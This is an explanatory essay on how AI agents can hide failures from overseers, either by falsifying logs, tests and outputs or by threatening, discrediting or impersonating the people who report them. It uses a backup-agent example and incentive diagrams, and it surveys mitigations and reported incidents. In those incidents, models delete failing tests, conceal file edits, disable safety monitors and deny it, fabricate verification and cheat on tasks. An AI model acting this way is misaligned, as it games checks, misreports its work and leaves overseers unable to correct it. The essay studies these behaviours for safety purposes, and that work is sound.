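# Corrupting the evidence overseers see versus acting against the people who report it

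## How an overseer learns what an agent has done

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, calling other programs and sending messages. The people responsible for an agent rarely watch each action. They learn what it has done from logs, automatic tests, the agent's own summaries and colleagues who notice that something has gone wrong, and they use this information to decide whether to correct the agent, retrain it or shut it down. An agent can therefore avoid correction without working any better if these people never learn of its failures. It can keep them from learning by falsifying the records they consult or by acting against the people who would report what they saw.

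For an overseer, corrupting evidence and acting against the people who report it are separate problems, because they do different damage and need different remedies. From the agent's side, it is reasonable to treat them as one problem, as some researchers do. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) ask in *REALab* how to design agents that pursue a given objective when the agents can influence every mechanism through which they learn the objective. Their examples range from doctored accounts to manipulated supervisors.

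### The backup agent

A company might have an AI agent run its nightly backups. The agent copies the customer database to separate storage and writes a line in a log. An automatic restore test then loads the new copy onto a spare machine and records a pass or a fail. Each morning an engineer reads the log and the test results and tells a manager about any failure. The manager can correct or replace the agent.

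The manager is the overseer, the person or body that can correct, retrain or stop the agent and that acts on the information it receives. The engineer is a reporter, a person who learns something about the agent's conduct and can tell the overseer. A customer who asks for an old invoice and discovers that the company has lost it is also a reporter, since a reporter need not be an employee or a whistleblower in the legal sense.

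Backups sometimes fail without anyone noticing. GitLab (2017), a company that hosts software code, recorded in its notes on a 2017 outage that its regular backups appeared to be producing files only a few bytes in size. According to Voss, a blogger who later retold the case, the backup script sent an e-mail whenever it failed, but after a change elsewhere in the company, the receiving end had rejected those e-mails for months. Nobody noticed, because a successful backup sent no e-mail either. No AI agent was involved in that case, but in April 2026, by the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted a small software firm's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider.

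### Five links from failure to correction

Suppose that on Tuesday night the copying breaks off and leaves an almost empty file. Five things have to line up before the manager does anything about it:

1. The actual state: no usable copy of Tuesday's data exists.
2. The recorded evidence: the log holds an error and the restore test a fail.
3. The reporter's belief: the engineer reads both on Wednesday and concludes that the backup failed.
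4. The report: she tells the manager.
5. The overseer's response: he believes her, and corrects or replaces the agent.

An agent can interfere at any link. At the first, it can choose which part of the job to get right. If the restore test loads only one table of the database, an agent that copies that table properly and neglects the rest will produce accurate records and a useless backup. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "specification gaming" for cases like this, where a system does well on an imperfect proxy but misses the outcome people wanted. It reserves the narrower term "measurement tampering" for cases where the system subverts several measurements at once, so that a bad outcome looks good.

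Measurement tampering happens at the second link. The agent deletes the error from the log and replaces the restore test with a script that always records a pass. Wednesday's results are then what Roger and colleagues call a fake positive, because every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad. The measurements would look the same in a real positive, where the backup exists. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a 2024 catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, separates interference with sensors or data collection from direct changes to the process that calculates a system's reward. The backup agent could make such a direct change by leaving the restore test alone and editing the program that turns its results into a weekly score.

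Accurate records can also fail to inform the engineer, because the engineer reads something else instead. Most people with a busy morning would read the agent's summary before the raw log. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) shows how easily a confident summary misleads. The paper studies customer-service agents that told customers a refund had gone through when the database held no record of one. Advani asked other language models to judge from transcripts whether the agent had completed its task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 means perfectly separating real from false successes, no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges took assured closing language as a sign of completion, and false successes contain plenty of it.

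At the fourth link the engineer knows the truth and the manager doesn't hear it. She may keep quiet because the agent has threatened to expose something about her, or her message may vanish on the way. In a test scenario from *I must delete the evidence* (2026), some agents followed a chief executive's orders and deleted incriminating messages about an employee who had meant to report fraud. At the fifth link the message arrives and the manager discounts it. (If he believes it, orders a correction and the agent ignores the order, the agent is resisting control. That is serious too, but the manager is no longer short of information.)

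### A false belief or a false statement

Evidence tampering means changing sensors, logs, tests or outputs so that they no longer show what happened. Pressure on reporters means acting on people so that they do not report what happened, report something else or are not believed.

The central difference between tampering with evidence and threatening the engineer who reports it is what she ends up believing. After successful tampering, she believes something false and reports it sincerely. After a successful threat, she may still know the truth but misreport it or say nothing. Someone who questioned her in private and credibly promised her safety could then learn the truth from her, but this wouldn't work after tampering because she never knew it.

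American criminal law draws a similar line. One subsection of Section 1512 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code covers corruptly altering, destroying or concealing a record to keep it from an official proceeding. Another covers intimidating, threatening, corruptly persuading or misleading a person, and a third covers harassment that dissuades someone from reporting an offence. The parallel is loose because the statute is about people and federal proceedings, but the drafters evidently found that a rule about documents was not enough to protect witnesses.

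### Cases that look like both

Some interference affects both a record and a person. One way to classify such a case is to ask what would have to be put right for the manager to learn the truth.

Suppose the agent shows the engineer a forged log, and she reports in good faith that all is well. The agent has acted on her, but this is best classed as evidence tampering, because she is still willing to report and an authentic copy of the log would correct her mistake. Roger and colleagues generated a story of this kind for their experiments, in which an AI with an impossible profit target builds a fake version of the company's bank website and sends the auditor a phishing e-mail to make sure he accepts it. Under a definition in the U.S. Code (2021), however, inviting reliance on a forged writing is "misleading conduct", which puts it beside threats as something done to a person. That classification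 suits a court deciding what the culprit did to the witness better than it suits an engineer deciding what to fix.

Discrediting a truthful reporter counts as pressure on reporters, even if she never feels any. Suppose an engineer reports that the backup failed, and the agent falsely tells her manager that the engineer has misread test results for months. The engineer's belief and report are true, but the manager now has a false belief about her. Kumar and colleagues mention a closely related case, in which an assistant undermines critical feedback by "persuading the user not to trust particular sources". Discrediting a reporter is the hardest of the mixed cases to classify, because an independent record would help to vindicate her. But the agent attacked her credibility rather than the record, and where no record exists, she has only her credibility to rely on.

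Impersonating the person who reports is a form of evidence tampering. For example, the agent might send the manager a message from the engineer's account saying that all restores passed. Nobody has deceived or frightened the engineer, and she may not know that the message exists. The manager has a forged document that looks like testimony, and the remedy is a way to verify who sent it. If the agent instead writes to the engineer in the manager's name and tells her to drop the matter, it is acting against the reporter by pressuring her.

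### The same loss, different repairs

A manager can't tell whether an agent has corrupted the evidence or acted against the people who report it, because either way he hears nothing or hears that all is well. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Processes*, an archived guidance page on section 1512, describes one broad prohibition that protects both the presentation of evidence and the communication of information to officers. The statute sets the same maximum sentence, twenty years, for altering a record as for threatening a witness.

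Tampering with the evidence and putting pressure on the engineer can reduce what the manager learns by exactly the same amount. Let *t* be the probability that tampering hides a failed backup from the engineer, and *s* the probability that, when she does know of a failure, pressure keeps her silent or makes the manager disbelieve her. The manager then learns of a failure with probability (1 − *t*)(1 − *s*). If one company has *t* = 0.9 and *s* = 0, and another has *t* = 0 and *s* = 0.9, the manager in each learns of one failure in ten. Suppose also that one backup in twenty fails and that the engineer never raises a false alarm. In either company, the chance that last night's backup failed, given that no report has persuaded the manager otherwise, is 0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95), or about 4.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent before he came to work. He has learned almost nothing about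 the backup, and he can't tell which company he is in.

But the fix for one company doesn't help the other. A log that the agent cannot alter lowers *t*, which restores nearly all the lost reports in the first company but none in the second, because the engineer there already knew about the problem. Guaranteeing her anonymity or her job may restore reports in the second company, but it does nothing in the first, where she would still believe the backups are fine and report that.

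The manager could have the restore test send its results straight to him instead of through the engineer. That may well be enough for a test with a clear pass or fail, but the results wouldn't include what only a person noticed, such as the agent repeatedly asking colleagues for passwords that a backup job doesn't need.

### Neither route needs malice or a plan

Words like "forge" and "threaten" suggest that the agent is scheming. Intent is relevant under the criminal statute, but only the effect matters to a manager without a backup, and intent is often impossible to establish. Kumar and colleagues write that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback from one that merely fails to keep the feedback working.

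False accounts of finished work turn up where nobody has found a scheme behind them:

- In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 per cent of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or left the gap out.
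- *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces much fabrication to "silent ingestion": a tool returns damaged data without any error, the agent accepts it at first sight, and a false answer grows on top. Agents that met a visible failure and retried the call three or more times fabricated in only 7 per cent of cases.
- According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value that their tool had not returned, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases. One extra sentence in the instructions, naming a way to signal failure, cut this by an order of magnitude.

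A determined deceiver would presumably not stop deceiving because of one sentence. These are closer to carelessness than to tampering, but they show how easily the second link can break. Advani's figures also suggest this. False success made up 45 per cent of failures in airline tasks and 47 per cent in retail, but only 3 per cent in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the state of the system independently. Advani cautions that more settings of that kind are needed to show that the checking caused the drop.

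Training can turn carelessness into something more systematic. Developers commonly train language models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and approval depends on what the evaluator can see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on an imperfect reward like this with training on an oracle, a reward that tracked the correct answer. The model trained on the imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong, and the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose much more than it did under oracle training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises the concern that training on human approval may give a system an incentive to exert control over the human as well as the feedback channel. If the company scores its backup agent by clean logs and few complaints from the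 engineer, the agent can raise its score by doctoring a log or by getting the engineer to stop complaining.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) saw one training run produce something like both corrupted evidence and action against the people who report it. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users who wanted to book a ticket. The booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted to it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to give a false output, saying that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to cast doubt on whether the user should travel at all, so that the failed booking would never come up. This second tactic only loosely resembles pressure on reporters,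 since it worked by influencing what the user wanted and threatened nobody, but it did keep a failure hidden by acting on a person.

Nobody had asked for either behaviour, and the model started out safety-trained. Williams and colleagues read the written reasoning of a model from a related experiment, with simulated users seeking therapy. The model almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it rarely expressed openly harmful motives. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's output. Even so, an overseer who suspects interference only after finding a stated intention to deceive could miss it for a long time.

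## Why an agent gains by influencing sensors or people

Whether an agent gains from doctoring a log or silencing an engineer depends on which outcomes raise its score and which of those its actions can affect. Causal influence diagrams help work this out by graphing an agent's decisions, its goals and the facts that connect the two, which shows which facts the agent may have an incentive to influence. "Incentive" here means that the highest-scoring behaviour works partly through that fact, and doesn't imply that the agent has a wish or plan.

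### The backup agent as a diagram

A diagram has decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means the first can affect the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. If the second node is a decision, the arrow means the agent knows the first node's value when it decides.

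*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) uses the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. Physical activity also affects fitness, but the system can't observe activity directly, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, arrows run from activity to the step count, from the step count to the recommendation, and from both activity and the recommendation to fitness.

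For the backup agent, the main chain looks like this:

decision → state → log → report → correction → utility

The decision covers everything the agent does tonight, including how carefully it copies the database, what it writes in the log and what messages it sends. The state, log, report and correction link a failed backup to the manager's response, and the report includes the engineer's belief. The decision also has arrows straight to the log, because the agent can write to it, and to the report, because the agent can send the engineer messages. The arrow from correction to utility represents an assumption that the agent's utility is lower when the manager corrects it, and the rest of the analysis depends on this assumption.

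### Which nodes the agent may gain from influencing

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has when influencing a variable is a means to its goal. Take an agent that already follows its best policy. Suppose that one variable *X*, say the log, came out as if the agent had made some other decision *d*, while the decision's other effects stayed the same. If the agent's expected utility would change, it has an instrumental control incentive on *X*. In symbols, for every optimal policy,

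E[*U*(*X*(*d*)) | *o*] ≠ E[*U* | *o*],

where *o* is what the agent knows when it decides, *X*(*d*) is the value *X* would take under *d*, and *U*(*X*(*d*)) is the utility if *d* made itself felt only through *X*.

In a diagram with a single decision, an instrumental control incentive on *X* is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to utility, so checking whether it is possible requires no calculation. If there is no such path, either the agent can't affect *X* or *X* can't affect the agent's utility. Whenever there is one, the graph can be filled in with numbers that produce the incentive.

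The log is on the path decision → log → report → correction → utility, and the report is also on the path decision → report → correction → utility. The log, the report and the manager's correction all meet the criterion, which applies in the same way to a text file and an engineer. *Agent Incentives* mentions the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced system would manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward, and interprets this as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

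But the state of the backup also lies on a path to utility, and the company wants it to. An agent that avoids correction by making good backups is doing its job. Taking away the agent's write access to the log doesn't take the log off every path, because the agent can still influence what the log records by changing what happens.

The diagram needs another node to separate honest influence from tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) adds a variable for the relationship between the facts and the observations that determine an agent's reward. In the backup diagram, this variable would be the accuracy of the log. If the agent can alter the log's accuracy, there is a path from the decision through accuracy to utility. Write protection is meant to remove the arrow from the decision to accuracy. The diagram also needs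 a similar node for the engineer's willingness to tell the manager what she knows, which threats can affect.

The criterion excludes things the agent can't affect and side effects that don't affect its utility. The agent would do better if the company had bought more reliable disks last year, but it can't change that purchase, so it has no instrumental control incentive over it. The agent may run up the electricity bill every night, but if the bill doesn't affect its utility, it gains nothing by raising it.

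### Information the agent uses and information others use

Suppose the agent also reads a gauge of free disk space each night before deciding where to put the copy. The gauge affects the agent's utility only through that choice. According to the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues, if every path from a variable to utility passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. The backup agent could therefore gain by recalibrating the gauge, but not by falsifying it. In the fitness example, the equivalent is updating the tracker's firmware so that it counts steps more accurately.

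This rule rests on the value of information. A fact has value to a decision-maker if knowing it before deciding would let her do strictly better. For someone deciding alone, this value is never negative, since she can always ignore what she learns. The backup log has positive value to the manager, who can order a new copy when he hears of a failure. But whenever a backup fails, an accurate log leads him to make a correction that lowers the agent's score. The agent has an incentive to spoil the log because the manager acts on it and the agent can't choose to ignore it for him.

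Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent has less incentive to tamper with observations it shares with its overseer, and that this restraint disappears when their observations are separate. For example, an agent that consults last night's log to see which files have changed would hurt its own work by filling the log with false entries. It seems unwise to rely on this restraint, though, because an agent with access to the file system could keep an accurate copy for itself and falsify the one that the engineer reads.

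An incentive to get accurate information can also be harmful, because it can lead an agent to pressure people to speak rather than to keep quiet. Some designs in the same paper give an agent a reason to learn as much as possible about what its user wants, and the paper warns that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

An agent may also withhold information from someone whose goals it shares. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which a human and an AI assistant have the same reward and each sees only part of the situation. The assistant interferes if it takes an action that gives the human strictly less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. An optimal assistant must sometimes interfere. For example, the backup agent might know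 which one of forty warnings matters and have no way to tell the engineer except by leaving out the other thirty-nine.

Emmons and colleagues reconcile this with the rule that information never has negative value by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of at single actions, because a human who knows the policy can learn something from what is missing. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference at the level of the whole policy. The assistant has another reason to suppress information if the human makes more mistakes when she has more to read. Missing log entries therefore don't prove that the agent's interests conflict with the company's, and a manager who sees only the gap can't tell whether they conflict.

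### How much the agent gains

Suppose a backup fails with probability 0.2, the engineer reports nine failures in ten, and every report leads to a correction that costs the agent 10 units of utility. The agent's expected loss each night is 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8. If it can bring the report rate down to 0.3, the expected loss falls to 0.6. The lower report rate is worth

0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3) × 10 = 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2

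to the agent. The sum is the same whether tampering or fear lowered the rate, and the choice between them depends on what each costs and risks.

The value of interference depends heavily on timing. If the agent knows that tonight's backup has failed, silence is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because there is certainly something to hide. Interference that takes 3 units of effort is therefore worthwhile after a known failure but not as a nightly precaution.

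The agent can gain just as much from honest work. If it cut its failure rate from 0.2 to about 0.067 and left the engineer alone, its expected loss would also fall to 0.6. The more reliable the agent is, the less it gains from interference. At a failure probability of 0.02, the same drop in the reporting rate is worth only 0.12. The company's loss is not part of the agent's calculation. If hearing of a failure in time spares the company a loss of 500 of the same units, the missing reports add 0.2 × 0.6 × 500 = 60 a night to its expected loss, fifty times what the agent gains.

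None of these numbers comes from the graph. *Agent Incentives* states that its results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram must already know what causes what. The reward-tampering paper adds that an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another, so a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. For example, if the manager replaces the agent every January regardless of what he hears, the correction doesn't depend on the report despite the arrow between them, and the agent gains nothing by silencing the engineer.

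The cost of 10 is the hardest number to justify. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) treats the overseer as a principal, someone who delegates work to an agent that knows more than he does. To realign an AI agent's incentives, a principal has to understand what motivates it or assume that it responds to incentives as people do. Even the signal used in training doesn't establish what motivates the agent. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of a learning algorithm that received the same feedback and found that they learned different behaviour.

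### Designs that remove the path

If the incentive runs along a path, a designer can try to remove the path. The agent can usually still write to the log and message the engineer, so most designs instead change what counts towards its score.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. They propose a path-specific objective, which scores the agent only on effects that don't pass through the delicate part. The designer replaces the actual state of that part with an estimate of what it would have been under some default behaviour. The estimate can come from a trusted policy or a forecast, or the designer can freeze the delicate part as it is now.

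In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person in and earns the 10 points. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path gains nothing by pushing them, so it takes the long path.

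For the backup agent, the delicate part would be the engineer's willingness to report. If the calculation holds the report rate at 0.9, the expected loss is 1.8 whether or not the agent frightens her, and only better backups will reduce it. The agent may still take advantage of changes it didn't cause. If the person in the illustration falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. A backup agent might take less care while the engineer is on holiday.

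This approach assumes that the designer knows the causal graph and can at least partly observe the delicate part, which is difficult when that part is somebody's state of mind. Someone must also estimate how the engineer would have behaved if the agent had not influenced her. Experiments can't establish this beyond a single step without further assumptions, so the designer needs a simulation or an approximation.

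The delicate part must also be stable, meaning the agent is unlikely to damage it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated content recommender, where users become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive to shift users' preferences slowed the drift but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, an agent with no incentive to silence the engineer could still send her so many routine messages that she stopped reading the log.

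Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval, a method that changes which action a supervisor rates. She bases each rating on how good the action's long-run consequences would be. In ordinary training, she rates the action the agent has just taken. Under decoupled approval, the agent picks two actions independently from the same policy, takes one, and asks her to rate the other.

For example, suppose copying the data properly deserves a rating of 5 and doctoring the log deserves 1, but doctoring also adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, doctoring earns 11 and copying earns 5, so the agent learns to doctor the log. Now suppose the agent chooses separately which option to carry out and which to ask about, picking each option half the time. It then doctors the log in half the cases whichever option it asks about, so the extra 10 adds 5 on average to either rating. Copying averages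 5 + 5 = 10 and doctoring averages 1 + 5 = 6. This restores the true difference of 4, so the agent learns to copy.

Uesato and colleagues tried this in REALab, a test platform built by Kumar and colleagues. The agent's task was to collect apples in a simulated building, and its feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
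|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| True rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

These results are averages over two training runs, and a network trained on the true rewards stood in for the human supervisor. Much of the improvement came from using approval at all, since an agent that maximises immediate approval has no reason to create future chances to tamper. It tampered only when it met the blocks on its way to the apples. That is less reassuring for a backup agent, which has a chance to tamper every night when it writes to its log. The agent learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time, and it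 tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The guarantee depends on tampering raising all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if it raises ratings of that action in particular. If doctoring the log adds 10 only when the question is about doctoring, doctoring averages 1 + 5 = 6 against 5 for copying, so the agent learns to doctor. Threats seem likely to work this way. A frightened engineer may keep criticising slow backups but avoid objecting to the threats. If fear makes her give everything full marks, no method can learn from her ratings. Even an unafraid engineer would need to judge the long-run results of actions the agent never took.

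Other designs fix the reward before the agent can influence it. *Agent Incentives* suggests scoring a content recommender on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer raises the score. A related design has the agent judge all future outcomes by its current reward function, which is meant to remove the gain from rewriting that function later.

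Whether an agent avoids correction depends on how it plans for changes to its reward function. In the reward-tampering paper, an agent in a grid world starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks more than diamonds, and a user will correct it if the agent walks past. An agent that considers how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though its current reward function will guide all its future actions has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. This second result also assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the world and depends only on the world's state. For the backup agent, the equivalent of avoiding the user would be stopping the engineer's report from reaching the manager.

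A fixed reward function does not protect its inputs either. If the rule counts passes in the restore log, it will count a forged pass. Everitt and colleagues consider basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs instead, so that the agent scores well only if its internal model represents a usable backup. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which Everitt and colleagues analyse in their 2019 paper, separates reward from influence by tossing a coin. On heads, people read the system's answer and the reward is zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system earns a reward if the answer is correct. Because people read the answer only when the reward is zero, the system gains nothing by using it to influence them. This suits a system that only answers questions, but the backup agent also copies files and sends messages,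 so it could affect the outcome on a night when nobody reads its summary.

Farquhar and colleagues show that decoupled approval and frozen preference models can be understood as path-specific objectives with different estimates of the delicate part, so both also need stability. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent can still have incentives to tamper after training if good checks prevented tampering while it was learning.

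### What a node leaves out

A node in these diagrams has a fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs. This describes a restore test reasonably well but not an engineer, who has her own goals and can anticipate a threat. She can also report the threat itself. If there is a one-in-twenty chance each night that she does, and the agent loses 30 from the manager's response, then the agent loses 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 on average by threatening her, which is more than the 1.2 it stood to gain.

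The manager can also adapt, because he can draw conclusions from silence. A morning without a report means a 2.4 per cent chance that the backup failed if the report rate is 0.9, and a 14.9 per cent chance if it is 0.3. A manager who knows that the rate has fallen might well order a test restore on quiet mornings, and silencing the engineer would then be worth less than 1.2 to the agent. The agent gets the full gain only if the manager still believes the old rate applies. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that a human who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes, though she remains more uncertain than she would be without the interference.

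A single-agent diagram can't derive any of these responses, so someone has to work them out beforehand and write them in as probabilities. The engineer's best choice depends on what she expects the agent and the manager to do, and theirs depend on what they expect of her. Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams handle this by giving each player their own decision and utility nodes. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes how later researchers refined these diagrams into structural causal games. In such a diagram, a threat changes what the engineer expects to happen if she speaks, and whether it silences her depends on what else she cares about.

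Recent work supplies parts of such a model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents what a human evaluator believes about an AI system's behaviour, whereas most earlier work modelled only the evaluator's choices. This helps to model evidence tampering, but it is less useful for modelling a threat to someone who already knows the truth. Emmons and colleagues make the human a full player, but she both observes and acts, so their model includes no reporting. A model of the backup company needs at least three players: the agent, the engineer who knows about the failure, and the manager who can act on it.

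Such a game also needs realistic figures, drawn from observation, for how people respond to threats. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes test environments in which one AI agent can harm another agent or a human stakeholder and threaten further harm. The target of the influence is an AI agent, and the paper cautions that ideas such as awareness and autonomy, which researchers use to classify influence on people, don't apply straightforwardly to AI agents. Its results would therefore apply more directly to a company that had replaced the engineer with an AI monitor.

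## How sensors, logs and outputs are falsified

The backup agent can hide a failure by changing the restore test before it runs or the log afterwards. It can also do so without changing either, by producing a file that passes the test but is useless as a backup. Developers and outside evaluators reported cases of all three methods in 2026, mostly involving agents that write software.

### Altering the test

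To alter the restore test, the agent needs permission to edit the test, its settings or the program that starts it. The manager then sees a pass that the altered test really did record, so protecting the log wouldn't help him. The edit usually remains on record, because most software teams keep a history of who changed which file and when. If the agent switched the test off instead, the only trace may be a missing result, which people easily overlook, as GitLab's staff did with their missing e-mails.

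Coding agents can often edit the tests that judge their work. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how it had tested the model. Its researchers had used another model to review several hundred thousand training transcripts, and found that Mythos Preview, like earlier models, had deleted failing tests instead of fixing the underlying fault. Anthropic also gave the model coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the card, it cheated 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

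In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had disabled some of its monitors during internal coding work. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two cases. One agent had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Another removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI also found several agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

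### Altering the record

If the restore test has already recorded a failure, the agent needs write access to the stored log to hide it. The engineer then sees a clean entry or no entry. A copy of the original log may survive elsewhere, and so may evidence of the rewriting. A transcript normally records the agent's commands, its written reasoning and the results it received. If the agent can't alter the transcript, the command it used to delete a log entry will remain there.

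Anthropic found cases like this when its staff used earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took steps to keep the edits out of the version history. Anthropic also looked closely at a permissions workaround and found that the model had designed it to disable itself after running. According to a comment in the code, this was meant to keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic concedes is technically plausible. The researchers could study the case because they still had the transcript.

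*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, listed 44 cases by June 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 combined overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. OpenAI's October disclosure makes the finding about monitors look out of date. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

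Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, still considered current systems relatively bad at concealment because recent incidents had left so much evidence in reasoning, logs and other telemetry. This is only partly reassuring, since his sample would not include an incident that left no evidence.

METR's catalogue leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which have had less reassuring results. In *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces*, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that when tampering raised an agent's score, all ten combinations of model and agent software altered their own record at least once.

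### Producing an output that passes

An agent can also defeat a check without altering the test or the log, if it can produce the output and has some idea of what the check looks for. The manager sees an intact test, an authentic log and a pass. Any trace is in the work itself, such as a claim that no command supports, or a program that contains the expected answer but no code to calculate it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from internal use. The model GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although by OpenAI's account it knew it had not. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script assigned the known target value, which the integral had never produced.

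In a related trick that programmers call special-casing, a program recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected results for those inputs alone. An agent needs read access to the test to do this, but not write access, so write-protecting the restore test would not stop a backup agent that knew which table the test loads.

Earlier versions of Mythos Preview sometimes fabricated evidence of success. When users asked them to find security flaws in software, they occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as if they were already there. Anthropic saw this only in an isolated test environment, never in actual software. In one training episode, the model used macros although the task forbade them. It also wrote that it had used none in an unused variable at the top of its script, apparently to fool an automated check. A backup agent could similarly add "verified" to the name of an empty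 file.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal that its final answer contains a false claim. OpenAI ran constructed tests with broken tools or impossible coding tasks, and used a monitor that read only the reasoning to look for dishonesty. GPT-5.6 Sol often recognised that its tools were unavailable, and sometimes planned to say so. Its final answer could still present unverified work as finished, and the monitor missed these cases because it couldn't see the answer. A reviewer needs to compare the answer with what the tools returned.

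False claims of completed work may be getting rarer. When OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model misrepresented its work about 30 per cent less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that its newer model was less likely than previous ones to falsely claim that it had completed a task. But in simulated internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues expect reward hacking, also called specification gaming, to become harder to remove as models get smarter.

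### How often agents do it

Estimates vary greatly with the setting. Two trackers compare models in constructed tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* covers CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* covers a tracker from the security company Gray Swan. The table lists their results alongside figures for Mythos Preview.

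| Behaviour | Setting | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview escalates its access when blocked, for example to recover hidden information | Training | About 0.2% of episodes | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview cheats on impossible coding tasks | Constructed test | 37.5%, or 20.0% with an instruction not to | *Reward Hacking* |
| Earlier versions break a rule, apparently knowingly, and try to conceal it | Internal use | Under 0.001% of interactions | Anthropic |
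| Earlier versions are clearly dishonest, for example by planting flaws | Internal use | Under 0.0002% of completions | Anthropic |
| Various models cheat in CheatBench | Constructed test | 11% to 78% | IT Brew |
| Various models hack rewards in Gray Swan's tests | Constructed test | 0.8% to 62.8% | Fakti.bg |

The constructed tests give agents an opportunity and a reason to cheat, which most ordinary work doesn't, so the cheating rates they measure can't predict how often a backup agent will falsify a log on a typical night. The rates are more informative about nights when the copying has failed and the agent would lose its score by reporting this honestly.

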